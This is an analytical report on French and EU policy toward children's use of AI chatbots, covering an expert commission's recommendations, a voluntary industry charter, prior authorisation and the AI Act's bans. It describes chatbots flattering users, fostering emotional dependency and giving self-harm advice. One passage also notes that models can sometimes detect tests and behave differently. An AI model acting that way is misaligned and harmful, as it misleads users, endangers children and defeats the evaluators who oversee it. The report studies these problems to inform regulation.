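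A use ban is also easiest to justify for this harm. No one has a good reason to use an image generator to undress a real child, so other users would lose almost nothing under a ban. Companies can also act quickly when they want to. In January 2026, Elon Musk restricted the image tools of his chatbot Grok after a wave of fake sexual images of women and children, as Nolan reported. But Macron's health test could miss this harm too, since such an image violates a child even if the child never becomes ill.

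### Benefits, and the case against blanket bans

Many children find chatbots useful. About a quarter of all the teenagers in the Pew survey called them extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, another quarter called them somewhat helpful, and 3% found them of little or no help. Among the teenagers surveyed, 36% expected AI to have a good effect on their own lives, while 15% expected a bad one. These are opinions, and the Turkish pupils who did best in practice with the ordinary chatbot might also have rated it highly.

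When LSE researchers studied children's use of generative AI in the global South, many children reported wrong answers and biased or harmful content. They proposed improvements such as support for more languages, better privacy controls and more reliable information about risks.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes the fullest case against banning chatbots for all minors. She wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies. She argues that politicians are copying rules made for social media, such as age checks and bans, although chatbots work differently. In her view, checking everyone's age inconveniences adults and makes companies collect more personal data, vague definitions of "harm" are hard to follow, and a ban cuts children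 off from useful tools. She also rejects the idea that chatbots are addictive and warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat.

Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for regulation, and she wants lawmakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. She proposes that parents mark a device once as belonging to a child, so that apps and websites could recognise a young user without asking for identity papers. Her objections are therefore much stronger against an age ban than against the ban on "certain uses" that Macron most plausibly meant.

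Her argument is weakest where it relies on parents. In the Pew survey, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of the parents said their teenager did. In the Common Sense survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children told a trusted adult. Parental controls can help families that set them up, but not children whose parents don't know about the chatbot.

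Bans can also create risks for children who are already attached to a chatbot. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Nolan, even lawyers for the families suing the company worried about how suddenly losing access would affect dependent children. Withdrawing access gradually and offering human help would be safer than ending it overnight.

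### How strong the evidence is

Macron named two risks to children, one to their mental health and one to their brains. There is considerably more evidence for the risk to mental health, but there is even more evidence of harm from sexual images.

| Harm | Strength of the evidence | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real children | Well shown | Better counts, including victims who do not know |
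| Weaker learning from chatbots that hand over answers | Well shown in one experiment | Repeats in other schools and subjects |
| Emotional dependency | Plausible | Studies that follow the same children for years |
| A chatbot's part in a particular suicide | Plausible, and disputed in court | Full transcripts and a court's findings |
| More loneliness, depression or suicide among children overall | Unknown | Studies that can separate cause from effect |
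| Lasting damage to the brain | Unknown | Repeated measurements of light and heavy users as they grow up |

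## The French expert report on generative AI and vulnerable users

Nine experts spent much of 2026 reviewing similar evidence. On 10 November, the day after the interview appeared, they gave Macron a 177-page report, "Protéger sans empêcher" ("Protect without preventing"), with 18 recommendations. The most far-reaching would keep consumer chatbots off the market until examiners had assessed them. The experts could not agree on whether to propose a ban on AI assistants.

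### Who wrote it

Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, requested the report on 20 February 2026 and asked for particular attention to minors. She assigned it to the Council on AI and Digital Technology (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), a public body that informs debate on these subjects, and the Council set up a commission. *Protéger sans empêcher*, the Council's web page presenting the report, lists three co-chairs. Serena Villata is an AI researcher who uses algorithms to study propaganda and hate speech. Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina are professors of psychiatry, and Benyamina also specialises in addiction. The commission's other six members are a neuropsychologist, two law professors, an economist, a co-founder of the research group AI Forensics and a co-director of Emmaüs Connect, a charity that helps people who struggle with digital services.

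None of the nine is listed as working for an AI company, but companies took part in the 55 hearings, as did doctors, researchers, regulators and child-protection groups. Hearings are a good way to learn what a psychiatrist sees in the clinic, but the commission had to rely on other people's studies to learn how common a problem is.

The report was due in May and came six months late, according to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on the French technology site 01net. The delay roughly halved the time Macron had left in office to act on it.

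### Who is vulnerable, and to what

The commission starts from the view that "we are all vulnerable" to generative AI, as quoted in Le Fil IA's *Nos vulnérabilités face à l’IA générative* (2026). This explains why the commission's report recommends so many rules for everyone despite its special emphasis on children. Minors are more vulnerable because their frontal lobes, which the commission links to critical thinking, are still maturing.

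The report is also the source of the Élysée's figure of 33 million French users, which puts France fifth in the world for use of generative AI. Nearly 70% of people aged 15 to 24 use it regularly, according to the AFP report in Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). One in four people aged 12 to 17 uses it every day.

Gaillard considers "cognitive weakening" the first danger. He told AFP that people hand tasks over to a chatbot and then never acquire the skills themselves. Benyamina calls the result a "cognitive debt". The comparison fits children better than adults, since an accountant who lets a chatbot write her letters has already learned to write.

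The next danger is emotional dependency, which the commission traces to two features of the products. The first is excessive personification, where a program has a name, talks about its feelings and presents itself as a confidant. The second is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and praise them at the expense of the truth. Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train chatbots. People compare several answers and pick the one they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. Since people often prefer agreement, the model gradually comes to agree with users more.

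The commission cites research in which 11 AI models sided with users much more often than humans did, even when the user described doing something harmful. People who received this approval wanted to come back, so companies have a commercial reason to keep their models flattering. Gaillard went further, describing a system that is always available and has "no other intention than to keep you online". That description better fits a service funded by advertising, which gains from every extra hour of conversation. A service that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the extra computing and may lose money on its heaviest users.

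The commission accepts that these business models are still taking shape, but warns of a move from the attention economy of social networks to an "economy of cognition". Vie publique's *IA générative : quelles vulnérabilités individuelles et collectives ?* (2026) explains that this economy would centre on users' emotions and psychological profiles. A social network can infer that a girl is unhappy with her skin from the videos she watches. She may tell a chatbot so directly, along with who teased her and what she has already tried, and an advertiser would pay more for that information. The main providers already train their models on such conversations unless the user objects, according to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA : la « pré-certification » annoncée n'est pas dans la charte* (2026), an article in a newspaper produced entirely by AI.

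The report covers AI toys separately. In tests by a campaign group, some toys told the user where to find knives and made sexual remarks. Manufacturers could prevent much of this before sale, which makes toys one of the easier cases for regulators.

The commission also covers digital violence, mainly sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), as well as bias and damage to democracy. It notes that 16% of French people used generative AI to help decide how to vote in the last municipal elections. But it also recognises benefits for isolated people and pupils with disabilities, and argues that the value of AI in education depends on how companies design the tools and how schools use them.

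### Three figures to treat with care

Some of the figures circulated with the report are much weaker than they look. According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, using chatbots for writing reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. The Élysée described this as a 55% reduction in cognitive faculties. As Le Courrier de France points out, the figure comes from the MIT essay-writing experiment and does not measure any faculty. It is the largest difference between two of the groups in how information passed between areas of the brain during a 20-minute task.

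The Council also states that 92% of adolescents admit spending more time on these tools than they would like. The survey covered 764 young people who already used AI, and the 92% includes anyone who overused at least one of four kinds of tool. For ChatGPT and similar chatbots alone, the share was 45%. A third figure, that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI, is based on answers from 107 young people, so it represents about 11 of them.

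These errors of presentation matter for a law based on Macron's test of risk to the "brain", because a company challenging such a law in court would probably attack the 55% figure first. They do not undermine the commission's main proposals, since a government can reasonably stop a toy from telling a child where to find knives without any figure for brain activity.

### The recommendations, and who could carry them out

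About ten of the 18 recommendations are priorities. The main proposals fall into seven groups, and France could carry out only some of them on its own:

| Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Independent review of consumer systems before and after launch | The EU, by law |
| Limits on flattery and humanlike design | The EU, by law |
| A high level of protection in systems that minors can reach | The EU, by law, for services sold across Europe |
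| Access for authorities and approved researchers to data on training, use and revenue | Mostly the EU, by law |
| Tougher action against AI-made sexual images | The French parliament |
| Education about AI from an early age | The French government, largely without a new law |
| A national protocol for information crises caused by AI | The French government, unless it needs new powers |

The first four depend on the EU because member states may not restrict the marketing or use of AI systems unless the AI Act expressly allows it, according to the Act's opening recital. A French law requiring ChatGPT to pass a French examination would therefore face an immediate legal challenge. The commission considers existing law only partial and poorly suited to these vulnerabilities, according to the chapter headings of the report by CIANum (the Council's French abbreviation).

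France has more room to act through criminal law. Sharing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent has been a crime there since 2024. The commission wants tougher action against creating such images, which would allow the police to step in before a picture spreads among classmates.

The crisis protocol, which has little to do with children, would let several ministries quickly detect and respond to a wave of AI-generated disinformation, such as a convincing fake video of a candidate spreading two days before an election.

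### A licence on the model of medicines

The commission's most demanding proposal would require a "multidisciplinary" assessment for a consumer system to enter the market and stay there. This is prior authorisation, which Le Fil IA compares with the approval of medicines.

A drug company has to show, usually through trials, that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness and group of patients. Regulators can approve it for adults but not for children, attach warnings, and withdraw it if problems appear later. A similar system for chatbots could be more useful than a simple yes or no. Examiners might, for instance, approve a homework tutor for twelve-year-olds but restrict an AI companion to adults.

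A multidisciplinary approach matters because different specialists would notice different faults. An engineer can check whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions. A psychiatrist might see that, over 200 messages, the chatbot gradually discourages a simulated lonely teenager from calling a friend. A teacher would want to know whether pupils learn anything.

The comparison with medicines also has weaknesses. A medicine treats a stated illness, but the same chatbot corrects spelling, explains fractions and discusses a grandfather's death, so examiners would have to choose which uses to test. Drug trials can take years, and a chatbot review that slow would often approve a model already retired by its maker. Shorter tests could catch sexual remarks or suicide instructions but would reveal little about dependency, so the assessments after launch may matter more than the first one, especially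 if researchers gain access to data on how long children talk to a product.

Professional tools would be exempt, which would spare hospitals and engineering firms a review intended for toys and chatbots. But a company could avoid the review by labeling its chatbot an office assistant, even if teenagers could still use it. A rule based on who uses a product would be harder to evade than one based on the seller's stated intention. Neither rule would cover a free model that a sixteen-year-old downloads and runs at home.

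### Design rules and protection for minors

The commission wants strict limits, from the design stage, on "excessive" flattery and humanlike behaviour. The aim is to stop companies from exploiting users' psychological vulnerabilities for profit, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). *IA : tous vulnérables*, a summary of an interview with Villata from CNRS, France's national research centre, describes the report as making a stricter demand, the removal of "any" emotional bias.

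The stricter version would be hard to apply to children. If a seven-year-old tells a chatbot that his drawing is terrible, a completely neutral answer may be worse for him than an encouraging one. The word "excessive" allows for kindness, but a law would need to define it.

Flattery is fairly easy to test. An examiner can give a chatbot the same wrong answer to a maths problem a thousand times, insist that it is right, and count how often the chatbot agrees. The examiner could also describe the same quarrel from each side and check whether the chatbot agrees with both people. Humanlike design is harder to score, but a law could forbid a program from telling a child that it is a real person. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than one that required regulators to prove a commercial motive.

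The commission recommends that systems accessible to minors block dangerous requests and filter content more strictly. Almost any free chatbot is accessible to a thirteen-year-old, so companies would have to apply the stricter filters to everyone or find out which users are children. Applying them to everyone avoids age checks but limits what adults can ask.

Blocking dangerous requests also needs care. If a child types that she wants to die, a blank refusal could leave her more alone than before. A good rule would forbid instructions for self-harm and require an answer that helps the child reach a person.

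The commission holds companies, not users or their families, responsible for protection, but it also calls for large-scale education about AI from the earliest age, so that children can use the technology well and keep their critical judgement. Lessons can help children resist a chatbot's flattery, since a pupil who has seen it praise two opposite essays may take its compliments less seriously. They are unlikely to do much for a five-year-old with a talking toy bear, or for a teenager who is attached to her AI companion despite knowing it is a program.

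### The disagreement over a ban

Arthur Barichard, the Council's director, told Le Monde that the rapporteurs could not agree on whether to propose a ban on AI assistants, EconoTimes reported. He was probably referring to the experts who wrote the report, though two of the Council's staff hold the title of rapporteur. It is unclear from his reported remark whether the ban would have covered everyone or only minors, or what reasons each side gave. The commission's findings include support for both positions.

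One argument for a ban is that the features that worry the commission also bring users back, so companies would have a constant incentive to reintroduce them in new forms, and regulators would always be responding to the previous version. A ban would also relieve parents of the burden more completely than any design rule. Gaillard's worry about skills applies even to an honest chatbot with no personality, because a child who lets it write every essay still does not learn to write.

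That last argument is weaker than it seems, because results from the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school experiment suggest that better design can prevent at least some of the loss.

The main argument against a ban is that it would most hurt people whom the commission believes AI helps, such as isolated people and disabled pupils, who might have nothing to replace the chatbot with. A ban would also be hard to enforce in a country with 33 million users. Many would switch to foreign services or downloadable models, some with no safeguards for children. It would also be odd for a government to train the whole population to use AI well while forbidding the main AI products.

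A ban on all AI assistants, even one limited to minors, would therefore take away too much given the available evidence. A ban on humanlike companions and chatbot toys for young children is much easier to defend, because the risk of attachment is greatest with these products and a book, a tutor program or an ordinary teddy bear could replace most of what children would lose. The experts might have found it easier to agree on this narrower ban than on assistants in general.

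### "Protect without preventing" and "ban"

The commission's main proposal is in one respect stricter than Macron's "it must be banned". A consumer product that failed the review would never go on sale, even if nobody had yet shown that it put children at risk. The commission would also protect adults, whom Macron's sentence leaves out.

Macron had come close to this position before the interview. EconoTimes quotes him as saying on 22 September that AI should not reach children until it had been "tested, evaluated and therefore authorized". He and the commission thus agree on checking products first, at least for children. In November he added the word "ban", on which the commission was divided.

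The commission's members insisted that they did not want to hold back the French or European economy, but they urged Macron to "take decisions". Gaillard warned that without such decisions, France would have to endure emotional dependency, disinformation and the loss of skills.

According to Le Fil IA, the government had not announced by 12 November which recommendations it would adopt. It could have begun with education and the crisis protocol, neither of which depends on Brussels or on a majority in the National Assembly. For children, the Élysée's first step was the voluntary charter it published the evening the report came out.

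## The voluntary charter on AI and children presented in Paris

The Élysée published the charter at 7:25 p.m. on 10 November for an international coalition that France had helped found four months earlier. The day before, Macron had said that companies would accept "pre-certification" of AI for children. According to Le Courrier de France, an AI-written newspaper, the word "certification" does not appear in the charter, and companies do the testing themselves.

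### The coalition behind the charter

France, Spain and Kenya chaired the launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI in Geneva on 7 July 2026, during the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 member states. Ten are European (France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria, Luxembourg, Malta, Estonia, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic), three are Asian (Japan, South Korea and Indonesia), three are in the Americas (Canada, Brazil and El Salvador) and two are African (Kenya and Morocco). Six UN bodies also belong, including the children's agency UNICEF and the human rights office.

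Four G7 countries are on the French list, but the United States, home to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Character.AI, is not. Sources differ slightly on the exact membership. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026), a UN News report, counts 17 countries and omits Malta. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) names Sweden and the European Union among the supporters, although neither is on the French list.

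Joining commits a government to fairly little. Members agreed to share evidence and write practical guidance, starting from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The convention gives children a right to be heard, so members also agreed to include children's views in the design and oversight of AI. The UN human rights office and its partners have since surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries. The children worried about fake images, companies exploiting their personal data, and AI replacing friends, family, teachers or therapists.

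The day before the launch, the UN secretary-general called for an "AI Child Safety Pledge", which the French Foreign Ministry said would be part of the coalition's work. The Paris charter may be a first version of that pledge.

### The roadmap of 22 September

Macron returned to the subject in New York on 22 September, at a meeting he chaired with the leaders of Spain, Kenya and Australia during the UN General Assembly. The four countries presented a roadmap backed by 26 states and eight UN bodies, according to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026). Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026) still put the coalition at 17 countries that day, so either some states backed the roadmap without joining or the UN's count was out of date.

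The roadmap covers 2026 and 2027. 정 (2026), in *"딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"*, a report on the South Korean news site iNews24, describes its main aims:

- in the long term, an approval procedure before release for AI services that claim to benefit children
- common criteria for assessing how AI affects children
- access for outside researchers to companies' models and related material
- attention to privacy and safety from the design stage
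- joint action against deepfakes and AI-made sexual images of children

The charter's first aim is prior authorisation, but it names neither an authority to give the approval nor a date. The requirement is also narrow. A maths tutor sold to parents would need approval because it claims to benefit children, but ChatGPT might not because it is a general product, even though many more teenagers use it and Adam Raine's parents blame it for his death. A toymaker could perhaps avoid the procedure by no longer labelling its toy "educational".

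Macron asked for more than this at the meeting, saying AI should be "tested, evaluated and therefore authorized" before it reaches children. A company can test and evaluate its own product, but authorisation is more demanding because it requires someone else who can refuse.

### What the charter contains

The charter opens with a preamble, then sets out common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. The first annex covers how the research programme is organised, and the second covers how to evaluate and communicate results. Three of the four parts after the preamble concern research, so the charter is at least as much an agreement to study AI's effects on children as a code of conduct.

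Le Courrier de France reports that companies will carry out the tests before release "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant), which weakens the promise considerably. The phrase sensibly exempts products such as software that reads X-rays, which has no need for tests with simulated children. But a company could also decide that its general chatbot is a product for adults and that these tests are not relevant to it. Such tests matter most for general chatbots, because nearly half of young people in France discuss personal matters with generative AI, according to the newspaper's account of the expert report.

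The research commitments look stronger. On the eve of publication, Hürriyet Daily News reported that AI laboratories would agree to allow independent evaluations of generative AI systems "placed on the market" and access to their models' data. That wording suggests outsiders would study products already on sale. Companies would check their products before independent researchers did, the reverse of the order in pre-certification.

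### Who joined

Macron's office said in advance that the charter would bring together "in particular" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Loupia wrote on the morning of 10 November that the two were due to commit to it that day. They very probably did, but these advance statements are weaker evidence than a signature. "In particular" implies that there were others, and the office's failure to mention Google, Meta or Character.AI does not show that they refused.

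The charter's signatories can be confused with those of other initiatives. The ten companies that Stanciuc (2026) names in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, including Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call, a separate declaration on the most advanced models. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), launched on the same day as the charter, covers children's health, food and education as well as their digital lives. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face joined iRAISE, an older coalition separate from the body that issued the charter.

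OpenAI had its own reasons to take part. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, it offers to work with France and the other G7 governments and argues that any G7 agreement should follow OpenAI's own principles. The first is that companies should know when a user is a minor and apply protections suited to the user's age, using age estimation that respects privacy. This duty would be substantial, and in one respect stricter than testing "where relevant", because companies would have to look for the children among their users. It would also suit OpenAI, which can afford age estimation more easily than a small competitor.

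### How prior authorisation would work

Suppose a small firm makes a maths tutor for ten-year-olds, using a model that it rents from a larger company. Under prior authorisation, the tutor would go through roughly these steps:

1. The firm applies to a public authority. It hands over the finished tutor, the hidden instructions it gives the model, and the results of its own tests.
2. The authority, or a laboratory that it has accredited, tests the tutor against a published standard. The standard might set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and forbid the tutor to pose as a human being.
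3. Psychologists and teachers look for faults that a count of bad answers would miss, such as a tutor that discourages pupils from asking their teacher.
4. The authority approves the tutor, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, for example that it forgets personal details after each lesson.
5. After release, the firm reports serious incidents, and the authority can suspend the approval.

The amount of testing needed depends largely on the standard. If examiners hold n conversations without a dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 produces a dangerous answer, they need about 30,000 conversations without one. For one in a million, they need about three million. No team of psychologists could hold that many, so a second AI model would have to play the child and a third would mark the answers, with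 people checking a sample.

The calculation holds only if the simulated conversations resemble real ones. Thousands of polite questions about fractions would reveal little about how the tutor answers a pupil who types that everyone hates her. The conversations must also be long enough. Le Courrier de France describes a test from the expert report in which a campaign group created ChatGPT profiles of 13-year-olds. The testers obtained advice on self-harm within two minutes, but a suicide plan only after 65 minutes. Other researchers have not reviewed the test, but if its results are right, an examiner who stopped after half an hour would have missed the suicide plan.

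Letting makers choose and pay the laboratory can also distort the results, because lenient laboratories will get more customers. The authority can avoid this by assigning the laboratory and charging the maker a fee.

Updates could soon put the approval out of date, but European rules for cars offer a possible solution. A manufacturer that alters an approved type of car has to tell the authority, which decides whether the change requires new tests. For a chatbot, the authority could rerun a fixed set of several thousand conversations after each update and order a full examination only if the answers had changed noticeably. It would have to keep the conversations secret, since makers could otherwise train their models to pass. Even then, a product might behave well during tests but not in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test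 conditions, and researchers have found AI models that can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

The charter, as Le Courrier de France and Hürriyet Daily News describe it, covers much less of this procedure:

| | Prior authorisation | The charter |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All that sell the products named in the law | Those that choose to join |
| Tests before release | Outside examiners, or company tests that they check | The company's own, "where relevant" |
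| Decision to release | A public authority | The company |
| Independent study after release | Yes, with a power to suspend | Yes, by researchers |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Loss of approval, and usually fines | Mostly bad publicity |

### Did companies accept "pre-certification"?

Macron's full phrase in Les Echos was "the principle of a pre-audit and pre-certification". By the next afternoon, his office was using milder language. The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) reports concrete commitments, made at the Forum, to guarantee that AI tools intended for children are "préalablement testés et évalués" (tested and evaluated beforehand). This wording includes neither "certification" nor "authorized", the term used in September.

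Macron mentioned a pre-audit and pre-certification. The charter includes only a weak form of pre-audit, because companies test their own chatbots, whereas an audit normally means that an outsider checks a company's work. According to Le Courrier de France, the text does not mention pre-certification. The newspaper is written by AI, so its reports need careful handling, but a missing word is easy to check, and the Élysée's own summary also suggests that pre-certification was left out.

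The words "the principle" offer the best defence of Macron's claim. Companies may have told him that they would accept certification once a law required it, in which case he was describing their attitude to a future law. His office presented the charter as "intended to inform national and European legislative debates", which fits that reading. But a company gives up nothing by accepting a principle before anyone has decided how hard the test will be or who can refuse a certificate.

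A voluntary promise can have legal force. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can be guilty of misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and a promise to test "where relevant" is hardly either. A promise to test every new model with simulated children, and to publish the date and results, would give a consumer group a much stronger basis for a complaint.

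### Access for researchers

"Access to their models' data" could mean access to the models themselves, to records of use, or to training data. With access to the models, researchers can run thousands of test conversations without the company closing their accounts. Records of use would show how long children talk to a chatbot, and how late at night. Training data might show where a particular behavior came from. Researchers studying emotional dependency most need the records of use, since only the company can see whether the same child comes back every evening for six months.

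Those records are also the most private. A conversation about a family quarrel can identify a child even after the company has removed the names. One solution is a secure system where approved researchers can run calculations on the conversations but not copy them, and can publish only figures for large groups.

Companies could also run better experiments. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, the adults who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how much to use it. A company could recruit teenagers whose families agree, switch off a suspect feature, such as memory for personal details, for a random half of them, and compare the two groups' loneliness and sleep after some months. An ethics committee might well approve such a study, because taking a suspect feature away from children is easier to justify than adding one. Governments would then have evidence on one of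 the main gaps in the case for a ban.

The research's independence will depend on who chooses and pays the researchers and whether a company can block publication. OpenAI says it is working with Stanford and Estonian researchers to study the national introduction of ChatGPT in Estonia's schools. Partnerships like this give researchers access they could not otherwise get, and the MIT trial shows that they can produce findings unfavorable to the product. But the company can end a partnership at any time, and researchers who hope for another have a reason to soften their criticism. A law can instead give researchers a right to data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms.

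Researchers also need to take some care over when they publish. If they find a question that gets suicide instructions out of a chatbot, publishing it at once would give the method to distressed teenagers. Security researchers handle the same problem by telling the company first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the company has time to fix the fault but can't bury the finding.

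### A step towards a law, or a substitute for one

Speed is the main argument for a charter. European laws take years, while a new model can reach millions of children in a week. "We don't have time to wait", UNICEF's Kaan Cetinturk said when the coalition began its work. A charter can also bind American companies, at least morally, while their government stays outside the coalition. And it could improve a later law. After a year of trials, legislators would know which tests catch real faults and what they cost, and companies that had already paid for testing would have a reason to support a law that made their competitors pay too.

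Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose office helped to found the coalition, told the New York meeting in September that "voluntary commitments are not enough". He wanted companies to assess the risks to human rights before a product reaches the market, under independent oversight. Reuters reported that Tom Siegel, who used to lead Google's trust and safety organisation, warned on the same day that rules technology companies write for themselves would not be enough. He called for stronger age checks and outside safety inspections. Both men spoke seven weeks before the charter came out, so they were not judging its text, but the companies' promise to test their own products when relevant is close to what they warned against.

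The 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights group that also belongs to iRAISE, argued in July that commercial incentives too often come before children's interests and that companies treat children's images, voices and conversations as commercial assets. A charter does not change those incentives. If a chatbot's warmth keeps teenagers subscribed, a company that makes it less warm loses money to any rival that has not signed.

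In April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and three smaller companies adopted voluntary principles to prevent the use of generative AI for child sexual abuse, according to Thorn (2024), the American charity that helped write them. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the nine. According to Le Courrier de France, the French expert report cites a campaign group's estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok later produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The French authorities opened an investigation. The voluntary principles did not cover xAI because it had never accepted them, whereas a law would have applied to it anyway.

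The charter is therefore useful for learning how to test chatbots, but it does little to keep a bad one away from children, because the makers of the worst products have the least reason to join. It could delay a law if a government under pressure from the industry cites it as proof that companies are already acting. Governments could reduce that risk by setting a deadline, for instance by announcing that they will legislate unless independent researchers have published tests of every major chatbot within a year.

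In early December the charter was less than four weeks old, which was too soon for a study of dependency to have produced results or for France or the EU to have turned its terms into law. The coalition's members agreed to continue their work at the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI in 2027, the last year of the roadmap. Macron leaves office that May, so his successor will decide how hard France presses the companies to keep their promises.

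## What European law already forbids

When Macron gave his interview, the AI Act already banned AI systems that seriously harm children by exploiting their age. The EU had also adopted a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, which took effect on 2 December, three weeks after the interview. Existing law is much weaker against emotional dependency when a regulator cannot prove any injury to the child.

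### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices throughout the EU. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight, two of which matter for chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone against subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation.

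The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break the second ban into four conditions. A regulator has to establish all of them:

1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Free services count, and so do foreign ones offered in the EU.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from the person's age, disability or situation. Everyone under 18 is a child for this purpose.
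3. The exploitation has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the behaviour and the harm. The ban on manipulation has the same structure, with a manipulative technique in place of the vulnerability, but it also requires that the technique appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban on exploitation leaves out this requirement because children are already less able to make such decisions, so it is usually easier to use on a child's behalf.

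Neither ban requires bad intent, so a chatbot that learned manipulative techniques from its training data can break the law even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Psychological harm counts, and the harm need not have happened yet. The European Commission accepts that a risk that is tolerable for adults is often not tolerable for children, and it recommends a precautionary approach where the potential harm is significant but uncertain. Article 5 also applies to models released free under an open-source licence.

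However, the Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act's threshold of "significant harm" that is "reasonably likely" is also much higher than Macron's "if there is a risk".

### Is a companion that makes a child dependent illegal?

The Commission's examples place one humanlike system under the ban and another outside it, though the two could have nearly the same features. The first simulates emotions, fosters an unhealthy attachment in children and distorts their understanding of real relationships, which the Commission treats as the kind of exploitation the ban covers. The second is a companion that responds to users' emotions to keep them more engaged, and the Commission places it outside the ban as long as serious harm or unhealthy dependency is unlikely.

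Suppose a 14-year-old talks to an AI companion for two hours every night, and it tells her each evening that it missed her. The first condition is easily met if the company offers the service in the EU. On the second, the company would have a fairly weak defence in saying that it treats adults the same way and so does not exploit her age. The guidelines define exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability, and they list children's tendency to form attachments to AI as one. Her loneliness alone would not count as a vulnerability, since anyone can be lonely.

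For the third condition, the regulator would need evidence of a substantial change in her behaviour, such as staying up until two in the morning or no longer seeing her friends, because enjoying the conversations is not enough.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Self-harm would clearly qualify as significant harm, and months of lost sleep might, but a few miserable days after she lost access probably would not, because the Commission gives less weight to short and reversible effects. The regulator would also have to link the harm to the companion, and nobody has yet run an experiment on children to test whether companions cause such harm in general. Under the guidelines, the company could also argue that it is not responsible for outside causes it could not foresee, such as trouble at home. OpenAI made a similar argument about Adam Raine's earlier illness.

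The company's own records could change the outcome. If an internal test showed that the "I missed you" messages kept under-16s online past midnight, and the company went on sending them, a regulator would have a much stronger case.

The talking bear's pleading in the earlier example is very likely legal. When the bear says it will be lonely, it exploits a six-year-old's age and probably changes what the child does, but ten more minutes of play is not significant harm. The guidelines do treat a toy as illegal if it offers virtual praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

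Suicide instructions fall somewhere between the two. The Commission lists a chatbot that promotes self-harm as an example of significant physical harm. But a chatbot that answers one dangerous question may not be manipulating or exploiting anyone. A chatbot that spends several months encouraging a distressed teenager to self-harm fits the ban much better. The guidelines also excuse incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider took appropriate precautions, so a case might depend on how good the company's safeguards were.

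Roeingh argues that the Act's drafters were not thinking of relationships between people and chatbots, a gap that the proposed EU KIDS Act is meant to fill. One smaller duty already applies to companion chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, certain AI systems have had to tell users that they are interacting with AI, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). That should stop a companion from passing as a human friend, but it does not limit how attached a child may become to it.

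### Fines, regulators and the missing cases

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to smaller businesses, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, so a parent or a charity could start a case.

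No regulator appears to have announced a decision against a chatbot under either ban by early December 2026. One reason is that the rules for enforcing the bans started only on 2 August 2026, although the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same date for the Commission's own powers. When Macron spoke, regulators had been able to enforce the bans for just over three months.

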